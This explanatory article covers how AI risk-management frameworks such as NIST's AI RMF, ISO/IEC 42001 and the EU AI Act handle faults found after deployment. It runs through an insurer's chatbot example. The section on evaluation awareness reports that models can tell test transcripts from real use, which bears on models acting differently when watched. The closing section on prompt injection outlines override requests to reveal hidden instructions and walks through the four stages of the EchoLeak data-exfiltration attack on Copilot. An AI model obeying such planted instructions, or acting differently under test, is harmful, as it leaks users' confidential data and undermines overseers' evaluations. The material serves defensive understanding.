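# How AI risk management frameworks handle risks discovered after deployment

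## What it means to discover a risk after deployment

AI risk management means finding the ways an AI system could do harm, judging how likely and serious each is, and reducing the risk to a level the organisation can accept. Much of this happens while developers are testing a system and deciding whether it is fit to release. Deployment begins when people start to rely on the system for real work, even in part. A risk discovered after that point may have existed earlier but been missed in testing, or it may be new because users have changed, somebody has invented an attack, or the system is being used in a setting its makers never considered.

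Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have published frameworks for handling risks discovered after deployment, ranging from voluntary guides to statutes. The frameworks differ a lot on who must monitor a released system, whom that organisation must tell, and how fast anyone must act.

An email assistant, for example, can involve three companies. A model developer trains a large language model and sells access to it. A software firm builds the assistant on that model, adding written instructions, a connection to the user's mailbox and permission to send replies. An insurer then buys the assistant for its claims staff.

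### Why testing before release misses things

The software firm will have tested the assistant on thousands of sample emails. Claims staff then connect it to mailboxes full of long forwarded threads, scanned attachments and messages in languages missing from the sample. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field for NIST, the US standards agency, in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They point out that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use, and that even rigorously tested models do not always perform as expected after release. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, also tend to measure a model alone, whereas the insurer uses a model with instructions, tools, filters and a mail server.

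Chance also affects whether testing reveals a risk. A language model usually picks each word at random, with some words more likely than others, so it can summarize the same email in two different ways. Suppose the assistant sends a reply to the wrong person once in 10,000 emails. A test of 1,000 emails has about a 90% chance (0.9999 to the power of 1,000) of missing the error. If customers together process a million emails a day, the error occurs about 100 times daily. Larger tests are more likely to catch it, but they cost more.

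They help much less when conditions change. "Drift" is the difference that develops between the data developers tested a system on and the data it later receives. The insurer may enter a new market or redesign its claim form, and customers may write differently once they know that software reads their messages first. Measuring how much performance has suffered usually requires correct answers to compare against, and Rao and colleagues note that these often arrive late, cost a lot or do not exist. The model developer may also replace the model the assistant runs on, so the software firm's test results no longer describe the current product.

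Attackers look for the rare input that a system gets wrong. An error rate of one in 10,000 may be tolerable when errors are random, but it offers little protection against an attacker who can send 10,000 emails, or who studies the defence and writes one email that defeats it. A test suite can only contain attacks that its developers knew about or thought of. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for moving AI security to continuous monitoring and updating.

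A newer difficulty is that models can often distinguish a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each of 12 models up to five closed questions about where a transcript came from. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest release did best in each of the three closed model families. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier reading models' internal activations could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7.

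Neither result shows that a model behaves better because it recognises a test. Li and colleagues measured an ability when models were asked to use it, and left open whether models use it unasked. Still, until someone has compared a clean test result with the model's behaviour in use, the result deserves somewhat less trust, though how much less is unknown.

### Flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

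People who report AI faults use four overlapping terms, of which "flaw" is the broadest. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines flaws as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of some policy, written or implied, on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw can exist without anyone intending harm and before any harm occurs. For example, if an AI assistant ranks complaints in imperfect English as less urgent, that is a flaw, and possibly a case of emergent bias, an unfair difference between groups that appears only in use.

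A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. For example, the assistant might obey instructions that a stranger has typed into an incoming email, an attack known as prompt injection. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and it often includes more than the software. Here, the hazard is the combination of an assistant that obeys such instructions, permission to send mail with nobody checking, and a mailbox full of medical records. An incident is the event itself, such as the assistant sending a claimant's records to a stranger. Usage varies, and Longpre and colleagues give "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same core definition, noting that safety engineers use the first term and security engineers the second.

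Legal duties attach to these words, and each law draws its own line. In the EU AI Act, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces it, a "serious incident" is one that leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of Union-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

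Leaking medical records might well count as a violation of fundamental rights, but the Act's duty to report covers only systems that it classes as high-risk, and an ordinary email assistant probably is not one. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, California's law on the most powerful models covers events such as loss of control, unauthorised tampering and the realisation of a catastrophic risk. It would almost certainly not cover the insurer's leak. If a law applies only once an incident has occurred, acting on a flaw that has not yet hurt anybody is voluntary.

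### Who can see a fault and who can fix it

A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work. Both terms come from the EU AI Act. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies six main categories of actor in the Act, including importers and distributors. Under the Act, the software firm is a "downstream provider" because it integrates a model into a system. Roles depend on what a company does, so an insurer that commissioned an assistant and ran it under its own name would be both provider and deployer.

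| Who | Role | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of the model | Traffic from many products, as far as privacy terms allow | The model: retraining, built-in safeguards, retirement of a version |
| Software firm | Provider of the assistant | Product logs and complaints from all its customers | Instructions, filters, permissions, choice of model |
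| Insurer | Deployer | Its own mailboxes, its staff, the people who suffer harm | Settings, human checks, whether to use the assistant at all |
| Claimant or outside researcher | Neither | A single failure, often without knowing which model lies behind it | Nothing directly; they can report it |

The insurer's staff will probably see the harm first, but they can do the least about its cause. The model developer can make the most thorough repair but may never hear of the problem. Rao and colleagues observe that model developers do not know how customers use their models unless deployers monitor that use and share what they find. The logs that would help may contain personal data that law or contract forbids anyone to pass on.

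Access also matters for diagnosis. In one exercise that Rao and colleagues cite, teams tried to detect a hidden objective in a model. The teams that succeeded relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. An insurer trying to explain its assistant's behaviour is in much the same position as that team.

The software firm can fix a lot itself, for instance by filtering incoming mail. But if the weakness is in the model, the filter protects only the firm's own customers, and every other product built on the model remains exposed.

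### The seven steps

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes conventional risk management as planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, with monitoring and reporting alongside. A fault in a released system is discovered in the middle of that cycle, when people are already exposed to it. Handling the fault takes seven steps, and if a framework omits one, that step may not happen.

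1. Detect. A claims handler finds a sent message that she did not write. Detection can also come from outside researchers or from post-deployment monitoring, meaning any measurement of a system in real use. EU law calls the provider's duty "post-market monitoring".
2. Assess. Somebody has to establish what happened, how many people it affects and whether it will happen again. Varying outputs make this harder, since the fault may not reappear on request. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that it was unclear what the plan was once an anomaly had come to light.
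3. Contain. The insurer switches off the assistant's permission to send mail, before anybody understands the cause. For providers, EU law separates withdrawal, which stops further supply, from recall, which takes back or disables a system that deployers already have.
4. Fix. The software firm adds a filter or a confirmation step, or the model developer retrains the model.
5. Verify the fix. Replaying the original email is a weak check, because an attacker will reword it. For random errors the arithmetic is demanding: it takes about 30,000 clean runs in a row to show with 95% confidence that an error now occurs less than once in 10,000.
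6. Report. Regulators, affected people and other companies using the same model may all need to know. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations which receive reports of AI flaws rarely pass them on.
7. Learn. The failure becomes a new test, a changed procedure or a different decision about the next release.

Developers may have to report an incident well before they have a fix. California requires them to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger.

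### Updating the system and updating the framework

A system update changes a deployed AI system. It may be a patch, a retrained model, a new filter, a return to an earlier version or a withdrawal. A framework update changes the guidance, standard or law. A software firm might release a new filter in an afternoon, while legislators need months or years to change a law.

When the EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, the law did not explicitly ban AI tools that produce fake nude images of real people. These tools then spread widely enough for lawmakers to want an explicit ban, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added one, which applies from 2 December 2026. The same amendment postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. According to White & Case's *EU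 AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, about eight months after the European Commission proposed it.

Frameworks can be revised for reasons other than failures. NIST describes its main AI guidance, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), as a "living document". A draft of its successor appeared nearly four years later, on 9 December 2026, after a White House plan had directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026) reports that the draft keeps the core recommendations and aims to be easier to use. A recent revision is therefore poor evidence that a framework reflects lessons from deployed systems.

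A framework can be good at keeping its own text current but bad at getting deployed systems fixed, or the reverse. Even monthly revisions to a voluntary guide would not require anyone to patch a system. A statute can force a recall within days even if its definitions describe the systems of five years ago. California's law at least provides a way to update its key definitions, since a state department may recommend changes to them.

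Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" is an unplanned change after release that affects a system's compliance or intended purpose, and it can require a new assessment. This stops a provider from turning an assessed product into a different one without scrutiny, but it could also make a provider hesitate to make an urgent repair.

### What stands behind each kind of framework

Voluntary guidance is not binding by itself. Organisations follow it because a customer writes it into a contract, a regulator refers to it or managers find it useful. A certifiable standard adds an outside auditor, who checks an organisation against written requirements and can refuse a certificate, which hurts organisations whose customers insist on one. But a management system certificate covers procedures, and a company with sound procedures can still release a faulty AI assistant.

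Public authorities enforce binding law with penalties. California's attorney general may seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, six weeks before the state's law takes effect (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The EU's AI Act leaves most penalties to member states, within limits it sets. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) credits mandatory transparency in the state laws with holding developers to their safety commitments, so a company's voluntary promises can acquire legal force.

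The main frameworks are these:

- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary US guidance for organisations that build or use AI. NIST (2026) calls the draft successor the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, "SI" standing for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI.
- ISO/IEC 42001 is a certifiable international standard for how an organisation manages AI, written mainly with narrow, single-purpose systems in mind.
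- The EU AI Act's high-risk rules will bind providers and deployers of AI in sensitive uses, such as hiring.
- The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers model providers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the Act.
- California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models.
- Developers' own frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, set out the tests and safeguards that a company promises to apply.
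- The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve specified future changes to an AI medical device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan.
- Flaw-reporting schemes, FLARE-AI among them, give outsiders a way to tell companies what they have found.

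## Voluntary guidance: NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, as Congress had directed in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. It is meant for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, in any sector. At its centre is the Core, a list of 72 short statements that NIST calls subcategories. Each describes a result, for example that somebody monitors how the system behaves in production, and leaves the organisation to work out how to get there. NIST sorts them into four functions:

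- Govern (19 subcategories) concerns the organisation itself: its policies, its training, its inventory of AI systems and who answers for what.
- Map (18) concerns context: what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- Measure (22) concerns testing and tracking, both before release and in operation.
- Manage (13) concerns action: which risks to treat first, how to respond to failures, when to switch a system off and whom to tell.

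NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) recommends putting the Govern function in place first. Most users would then start with Map, continue to Measure or Manage, and keep returning to all four functions as the system and its surroundings change. The Core is not a checklist, and an organisation may adopt only some of it. NIST does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable, so the organisation sets its own limit where no law or industry rule does.

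In the 2023 text, NIST accounts for risks that appear late, warning that a risk can lie dormant and grow as a system changes. It also says that AI may need more frequent maintenance than ordinary software because of drift. A companion website, the Playbook, lists suggested actions for each subcategory.

### Eight subcategories and one wrong deadline

Eight of the 72 subcategories bear most directly on risks found after release, and one example can illustrate all of them. Suppose the insurer with the email assistant also runs a website chatbot, built by the same software firm, to answer customers' questions about their cover. One home policy that the insurer no longer sells gives customers 30 days to report water damage. The chatbot tells them they have 90 days, which is the limit in the newer policies. The firm tested the chatbot only on those newer policies. The question comes up in one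 conversation in 2,000, so at 10,000 conversations a week, about five customers a week get the wrong deadline.

Under Measure 3.1, an organisation has people, methods and records in place to identify and track risks regularly, including unanticipated ones, partly by comparing intended with actual performance. The insurer might meet this wording by having an employee check 100 conversations a week against the policy documents. Those checks would take 20 weeks on average to turn up the error, and by then about 100 customers would have received it. NIST does not define "regularly" or suggest a sample size, so an insurer that checks 100 conversations a week and one that checks 5,000 can both claim to meet the subcategory.

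Measure 3.2 covers risks that are hard to measure with existing techniques. Organisations are only expected to "consider" ways of tracking them, so discussing them at a meeting might be enough. The measure is still relevant to the chatbot, because comparing its answers with policy documents can catch a wrong number but is much less reliable at catching an accurate answer that omits an exception the customer needed. As a rough substitute, the insurer could count the claims it rejects as late and check how many of those customers had used the chatbot. That count could have exposed the wrong deadline within a couple of months.

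Measure 3.3 calls for a way for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes, and for the organisation to use those reports when it evaluates the system. A feedback button under each answer would not have helped much here, because customers had no reason to doubt the deadline when they read it. Rao and colleagues also record that one participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore automated surveys unless they were unhappy. The useful complaint comes weeks later, when a customer whose claim has failed contacts the claims department. Somebody there has to realise that the complaint concerns the chatbot and pass it on. NIST does not specify how quickly the insurer must answer, or whether an appeal must reach a person who can reverse the decision.

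Manage 4.1 calls for a working plan for monitoring after deployment that covers user input, appeal and override, incident response, recovery, change management and decommissioning. The *Manage* page of NIST's Playbook suggests that organisations attack their own systems at set intervals to find weaknesses, and that they share errors, near-misses and attack patterns with incident databases and with organisations that run similar systems. It does not specify the intervals. Three years later, NIST's *New Report* page still listed how often to monitor systems as an open question.

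Manage 2.3 covers this situation: "Procedures are followed to respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk". The procedure has to be general, because nobody can write one for a specific fault they haven't thought of. The insurer needs to decide in advance who takes charge, who judges how serious the fault is, and whom to call at the software firm. NIST suggests regularly reviewing response plans, having a tested way to deactivate important systems, and decommissioning any system whose risk exceeds what the organisation tolerates. The subcategory sets no time limit, so an insurer that takes three months to respond still meets it if it follows its procedure throughout.

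Manage 2.4 concerns the off switch. The organisation has mechanisms, and people who know that the job is theirs, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use. For the chatbot, superseding could mean sending every question about deadlines to a member of staff. Disengaging could mean blocking questions about the old policy, and deactivating would take the whole chatbot offline. NIST lists circumstances in which such steps may be necessary:

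- the system has reached the end of its life
- its risks exceed the organisation's tolerance
- the organisation lacks the capacity to fix it adequately
- the feasible fixes would fall short of legal or other standards
- monitoring has revealed an approaching risk that nobody can reduce in time

The Playbook's guidance on Manage 2.4 is among its most practical. NIST recommends backup systems, thresholds that trigger a shutdown, and a review of the shutdown's own consequences, which for the insurer would include a sudden queue of callers. It also recommends that staff preserve evidence for forensic, regulatory and legal review, find the root cause, and have criteria for putting a repaired component back into service. The organisation again chooses its own thresholds, so the insurer could decide to tolerate five wrong deadlines a week without contradicting Manage 2.4.

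Under Manage 4.3, the organisation tells "relevant AI actors, including affected communities" about incidents and errors, and documents how it tracked them and recovered. The insurer would search its logs for customers who received the wrong deadline and write to them, ideally before their 30 days ran out. It would also tell the software firm, which may have sold the same chatbot to other insurers. NIST recommends keeping a running record of errors and near-misses, with dates, numbers of reports, severity and responses, and another of system changes, with the reason for each and how staff tested it. The subcategory sets no deadline or severity threshold and does not mention regulators. It also leaves the company to decide which actors are "relevant", and the company may be tempted to exclude its customers.

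Under Manage 4.2, which covers learning, organisations build measurable improvement activities into system updates and regularly involve interested parties. NIST notes that an improvement may be a change to business procedures, so it need not change the model. For the insurer, the best improvement might be a rule that it honours any deadline its chatbot has given. The software firm could add every policy still in force to its test set.

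All eight share two weaknesses. The first is that none of them plainly requires anyone to show that a repair worked. Measure 1.2, elsewhere in the Core, calls for organisations to regularly assess whether their existing controls are effective, and the Playbook's change record and redeployment criteria help. But a company could follow all eight and never rerun the question about water damage.

The other is the division of labour. NIST holds that everyone involved shares responsibility for making a system trustworthy, and that each party should manage risk in whatever it develops, deploys or uses. Govern 2.1 calls for an organisation to document who does what internally, but the framework doesn't assign tasks between the insurer, the software firm and the model developer. The insurer can reasonably assume that the software firm checks the answers, and the firm can assume that the insurer knows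 its own policies. Unless their contract settles the matter, each can read the framework and conclude that the other is responsible.

### What the Generative AI Profile adds

A "profile" applies the Core to a particular technology, sector or use. In July 2024 NIST issued one for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. The summary page *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* lists the 12 risks the profile covers, including harmful bias, data privacy, information security, supply-chain risks, and "confabulation", NIST's word for false content that a model presents with confidence. The chatbot's 90-day figure would count as confabulation.

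For each risk, the profile lists suggested actions under the existing subcategories, about 200 in all. Some directly address the gaps in the chatbot case. Under Manage 2.3, NIST suggests that response plans cover the whole supply chain and include contact details and a format for notifying companies downstream. Under Manage 2.4, it suggests regularly reviewed criteria for deactivation, a process for escalating incidents to whoever has authority over risk, and a notice to those affected that gives reasons, workarounds and alternatives. Under Manage 4.3, it suggests checking after each incident whether the response plan was followed and whether it worked.

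With those in place, the software firm would have had a contact at the model developer and at each of its own customers. But the actions are still voluntary and contain no numbers, so an insurer still has to work out its own criteria for switching off a chatbot.

### What practitioners told NIST about monitoring

Most of the eight subcategories presuppose that organisations know how to monitor a deployed system. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation studied whether they do, and Rao and colleagues published the results in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The team began with 23 papers that either described real cases of monitoring or developed methods for it, and drafted categories from them. It held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts from universities and industry and by specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The team expanded the literature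 to 87 papers by following citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop comments by theme, and the team applied the same scheme to extracts from the papers.

This design is good for collecting problems but poor for measuring how common they are, because the comments were recorded in notes without names and came from people interested enough in monitoring to attend. A complaint in the report shows that someone who works on monitoring has met the problem, but not what share of companies have.

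The team arrived at six categories of monitoring, which apply to the insurer's chatbot roughly as follows.

| Category | What it checks | A question for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Do its answers match the policies? |
| Operational | Whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure | Do all its servers use the same policy files? |
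| Human factors | Whether people get clear, high-quality output | Do customers know which policy an answer refers to? |
| Security | Whether the system withstands attack and misuse | Can a stranger extract a customer's details? |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and directives | Do its answers meet the rules on selling insurance? |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether wider effects promote "human flourishing" | Are people losing valid claims because they trust chatbots? |

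Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while security took up a larger share of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that this imbalance and the range of human-factors problems may mean researchers have neglected the subject. The wrong deadline is partly a human-factors problem, because the chatbot can run perfectly and resist every attack but still leave customers with a false belief that costs them money.

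Participants complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against" and said it was often unclear what to measure. Papers in the review add that there is no agreed set of metrics, and that each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria for what to include. Part of the difficulty is that what to monitor depends so much on how a system is used. A hospital, for example, has no use for a measure of whether an insurance chatbot gives correct deadlines. Participants said such differences kept them from building common tools. Rao and colleagues also cite a more hopeful suggestion from one of the papers, that usable methods may already exist under other names in research outside AI.

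The pace of change makes all this harder. Participants struggled to keep up with vendors who add AI features to products already in use, because each feature needs a policy check and some form of monitoring before staff rely on it, and documentation falls behind. Human reviewers cannot read everything once a system has millions of users, and participants were unsure how to divide the reviewing between people and other models. Rao and colleagues quote Manheim and others, who argue that standards written today are "unlikely to be sufficient in a year". This prediction is more plausible for a list of test methods than for a rule such as "know who can switch the system off".

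Monitoring is also expensive, especially when it needs human reviewers, and one participant pointed out that vendors have no reason to build it unless customers will pay for it. The insurer could have found its error in days by checking every answer about a deadline, but it would have had to decide the checks were worth the cost before it knew there was an error.

Three years after NIST published Measure 3.1 and Manage 4.1, practitioners were telling NIST that they lacked agreed methods for monitoring deployed AI systems. NIST AI 800-4 documents this gap but recommends no metrics, sample sizes or intervals.

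### How NIST revises its guidance

The framework includes a procedure for updating it. Major revisions change the first number of the version and minor ones change the second, so a minor revision of version 1.0 would be 1.1. A table records the date and content of each change. NIST also committed to reviewing the framework regularly, and expected a review with formal input from the AI community "no later than 2028".

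NIST planned to update the Playbook more often. The first complete version dates from 30 March 2023, according to a web page that NIST later updated (NIST, 2022). Anyone may send comments at any time, and NIST planned to work through them twice a year. NIST's *Playbook FAQ* says there will never be a "final version", because the Playbook is meant to keep changing.

NIST designed the Playbook to change more quickly than the framework, but it is now waiting to revise the framework before updating the Playbook. On the Playbook's home page, NIST still promises new releases "approximately twice per year", below a notice that the Playbook will be updated after the framework has been revised. The FAQ is also out of date, and still describes the 2023 framework as a draft that NIST will publish in January 2023.

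In the meantime NIST has mostly added documents. The Generative AI Profile was followed by a preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). In April 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposed a profile for power, water and other critical infrastructure. In November 2026 NIST released a draft update of its taxonomy of attacks for comment (NIST, 2026). It also published a workshop report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026). New documents are quicker to produce than a revision of the Core, and they let specialists go into detail. But an insurer's risk manager now has to find half a dozen publications, several of them drafts, and work out how they fit together.

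### The draft 2.0

NIST released the draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 on 9 December 2026, drawing on more than three years of comments and experience from users. According to gHale, the draft keeps the four functions and the 72 subcategories and is backward-compatible, so organisations already using version 1.0 will not have to change much.

Most of the additions change emphasis. gHale reports a new focus on generative AI and on agents, which are AI systems that use other software to carry out tasks in many steps. The draft also ties the functions more closely to the stages of a system's life, gives more weight to the benefits risk management can bring, and clarifies an organisation's roles and activities. That last change could matter most for faults found late, if it helps the insurer and the software firm see which of them should be checking the chatbot's answers.

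NIST's numbering rule uses "2.0" for a major revision. The draft keeps the same structure and number of subcategories and requires few changes from existing users, so it looks more like a 1.1. The number may reflect only the new name or the amount of rewritten text, so it isn't good evidence that NIST has rethought how to handle a risk discovered after release.

The White House's instruction to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion may also have affected this. In the 2023 version, the Govern 3 category covers workforce diversity. NIST wanted diverse teams for a practical reason, which was that people with different backgrounds discuss more of their assumptions openly, giving them more opportunities to notice problems, including emergent ones. The framework still has 72 subcategories, so NIST has presumably reworded or replaced the ones in Govern 3. An organisation can keep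 using diverse teams whatever the new text contains.

NIST is taking public comments on the draft for 60 days, until 8 February 2027, well ahead of its 2028 date. It also scheduled a public webinar for 15 December. The text could still change before it is final.

### ISO/IEC 42001: corrective action with an auditor

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The reference page *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* calls it "the certifiable complement" to NIST's framework. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard with the same structure as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. Its main clauses use the word "shall", and an organisation must meet all of them to be certified.

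Several of these requirements apply once a system is in operation. The organisation must decide what to monitor, how and when, and keep evidence of the results. It must repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever significant changes occur. It must treat any new risk that an assessment identifies as needing treatment, and review any treatment that proves ineffective. An annex adds controls that cover performance monitoring, repairs, updates, a way for outsiders to report harm, and a plan for telling users about incidents. The organisation may leave out a control if it can justify the omission.

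ISO/IEC 42001 is firmer than NIST's Core on corrective action. When an organisation has a "nonconformity", a failure to meet a requirement, it has to control and correct the failure and deal with its consequences. It then has to look for the cause, check whether similar failures exist or could occur elsewhere, act on what it finds, and review whether the action worked. In the chatbot example, the insurer would have to correct the 90 days, find out why the old policy was missing from the tests, and look for other missing policies. It would also have to check later that the repair was still working, a step that Manage 2.3 does not include.

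Whether the wrong deadline counts as a nonconformity depends on the insurer's requirements. If the insurer had a rule that every answer must match the customer's policy, the wrong deadline breaks it, and corrective action follows. Without such a rule, the insurer could argue that its management system worked as designed and the chatbot was merely wrong. An organisation with vague objectives therefore has fewer nonconformities to correct. A good auditor will challenge vague objectives but cannot write better ones for the client.

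An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit by an independent certification body at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal. Surveillance audits cover part of the management system, typically including complaints, internal audits and progress on earlier nonconformities. A company that logged the chatbot complaint and then did nothing would risk a finding against it and, eventually, the loss of its certificate. NIST's framework has no comparable audits, though an annual audit is too infrequent to catch an error while customers are still receiving it.

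ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, is closer to NIST's framework than ISO/IEC 42001 is. It offers guidance on managing AI risk but no certification, and it adapts ISO 31000, the general risk management standard from which NIST also took some of its definitions. An organisation can use ISO/IEC 23894 to decide which risks matter and ISO/IEC 42001 to show an auditor that it acts on them. Neither standard determines what the law requires. One of the papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed found that the ISO standards it assessed and the EU AI Act define "AI system" differently.

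ISO is no faster than NIST at revising its texts. Its rules call for a review of every international standard at least once every five years, after which national members vote to confirm, revise or withdraw it. The review of ISO/IEC 42001 is due by the end of 2028, the same year as NIST's deadline. Members can start a revision earlier, but many countries have to agree on it, and certified companies then need time to adapt.

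### Is NIST too slow?

The dates support the charge, since nearly four years separate the 2023 framework from the first draft of its successor. In that time, chatbots went from a novelty to everyday business software, and companies began to hand whole tasks to agents. Based on a mathematical proof it announced in June 2026, NIST has argued that AI security needs continuous updating, yet it has put its own Playbook on hold. The reference page *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* rates the 2023 framework's coverage of a list of agent risks, giving only "partial" for missing guardrails and "none" for rogue agents.

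That rating also illustrates the argument for keeping guidance stable. The 2023 text has no passage on rogue agents, but Manage 2.4 still applies to them, because it requires that someone be able to switch the system off and know that this is their job. The same requirement applied to the insurer's chatbot and would have applied to a credit-scoring model in 2010. Companies have built the subcategories into their policies, contracts and training, all of which they must review whenever the wording changes. Risk managers who have to relearn the framework each year also have less time to manage the systems themselves. There is a reasonable case that the Core should change about as often as it has.

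The case does not extend to the Playbook. Its suggested actions go out of date faster than advice like "know who can switch it off", and contracts do not depend on them in the same way. NIST chose a website with regular releases for that reason. By March 2026, its own workshops had also produced a long list of what practitioners needed, including methods for detecting drift, ways to choose thresholds, and guidance on what to do after an anomaly. NIST could have started adding provisional answers to the Playbook without changing the Core. Holding the Playbook back until the revision is finished is useful because it keeps the two consistent, but it leaves users with old advice when they most need updates.

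But more frequent revision would have done little for the customers given the wrong deadline. The insurer lacked a minimum sample size, a threshold for switching the chatbot off and a time limit for warning the people affected. NIST deliberately left these out so that one document could serve a hospital, a bank and a two-person software firm, and a version 3.0 written on the same principle would leave them out too.

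## Prompt injection

Prompt injection is harder to deal with than the insurer's chatbot error, which was accidental and simple to fix once somebody noticed the wrong deadline. In prompt injection, an attacker tries to cause the fault, and no known fix removes it completely. One line in a stranger's message could make the email assistant forward ten medical reports to an outside address.

### One channel for instructions and data

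Before answering a claims handler, the assistant combines the software firm's standing instructions, the handler's request, and any emails the request concerns into a single text, in that order. The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each new token from all the tokens before it. Developers insert markers to show where the instructions end and the emails begin, and they train models to give the instructions priority. But the markers are part of the same text, and the priority depends on the model's training, with no separate software to enforce it. A stranger's email can therefore sometimes override the software firm's instructions.

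*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, traces many weaknesses of language models to this missing separation. It compares prompt injection to SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and badly written software runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database never treats a surname as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because a model has to interpret an email to summarise it, and it interprets any instructions in the email by the same process.

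In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker. A customer might tell the insurer's chatbot to ignore its rules and reveal its hidden instructions, which software firms often regard as trade secrets. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small, fixed set of such requests extracted more than 60% of the hidden instructions tested. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in something the system will read later, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. The user is the victim and may never see the planted text. Indirect injection is more serious for the insurer because an attacker can do it without an account, using only the claims department's address.

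NIST's 2024 catalogue also classifies jailbreaks as direct prompt injection. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to break its own safety rules, for instance to obtain instructions for making a weapon. The programmer Simon Willison called this a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a blog post about the catalogue. He coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 for attacks on applications that mix trusted instructions with untrusted text. The distinction affects who has to act. Only the model developer can retrain a model that gives out dangerous information, but the software firm that builds an application decides whether strangers' emails reach a model that has permission to send mail. The next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), retitled the chapter "Direct Prompting Attacks", a heading that does not classify jailbreaks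 as prompt injection.

The 2024 edition groups the defences into three kinds. Developers can train a model to resist, format the text so that the model is more likely to recognise untrusted parts, or use a filter or a second model to detect suspicious text. Vassilev and colleagues judged that these provide "a measure of protection but not full immunity". When NIST announced the catalogue, it similarly warned that developers have no foolproof defence.

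### EchoLeak: one flaw, five months

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, documents and chats. In January 2025 researchers at the security firm Aim Security told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak that material. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and it later received the public catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. In general terms, the attack had four stages:

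1. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions worded as if they were meant for a human reader. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions let it through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files.
3. Following the planted instructions, the model put confidential details from those files into a web address in its answer.
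4. The employee's software contacted that address automatically, in order to display an image, and so delivered the details to the attacker.

The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, which makes it critical.

Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told *Fortune* that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. Microsoft completed the fix that month, and Aim published its findings on 11 June 2025. Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers and that customers did not need to do anything, because it had made the change on its own servers. This is an advantage over ordinary software, where a patch protects only the customers who install it.

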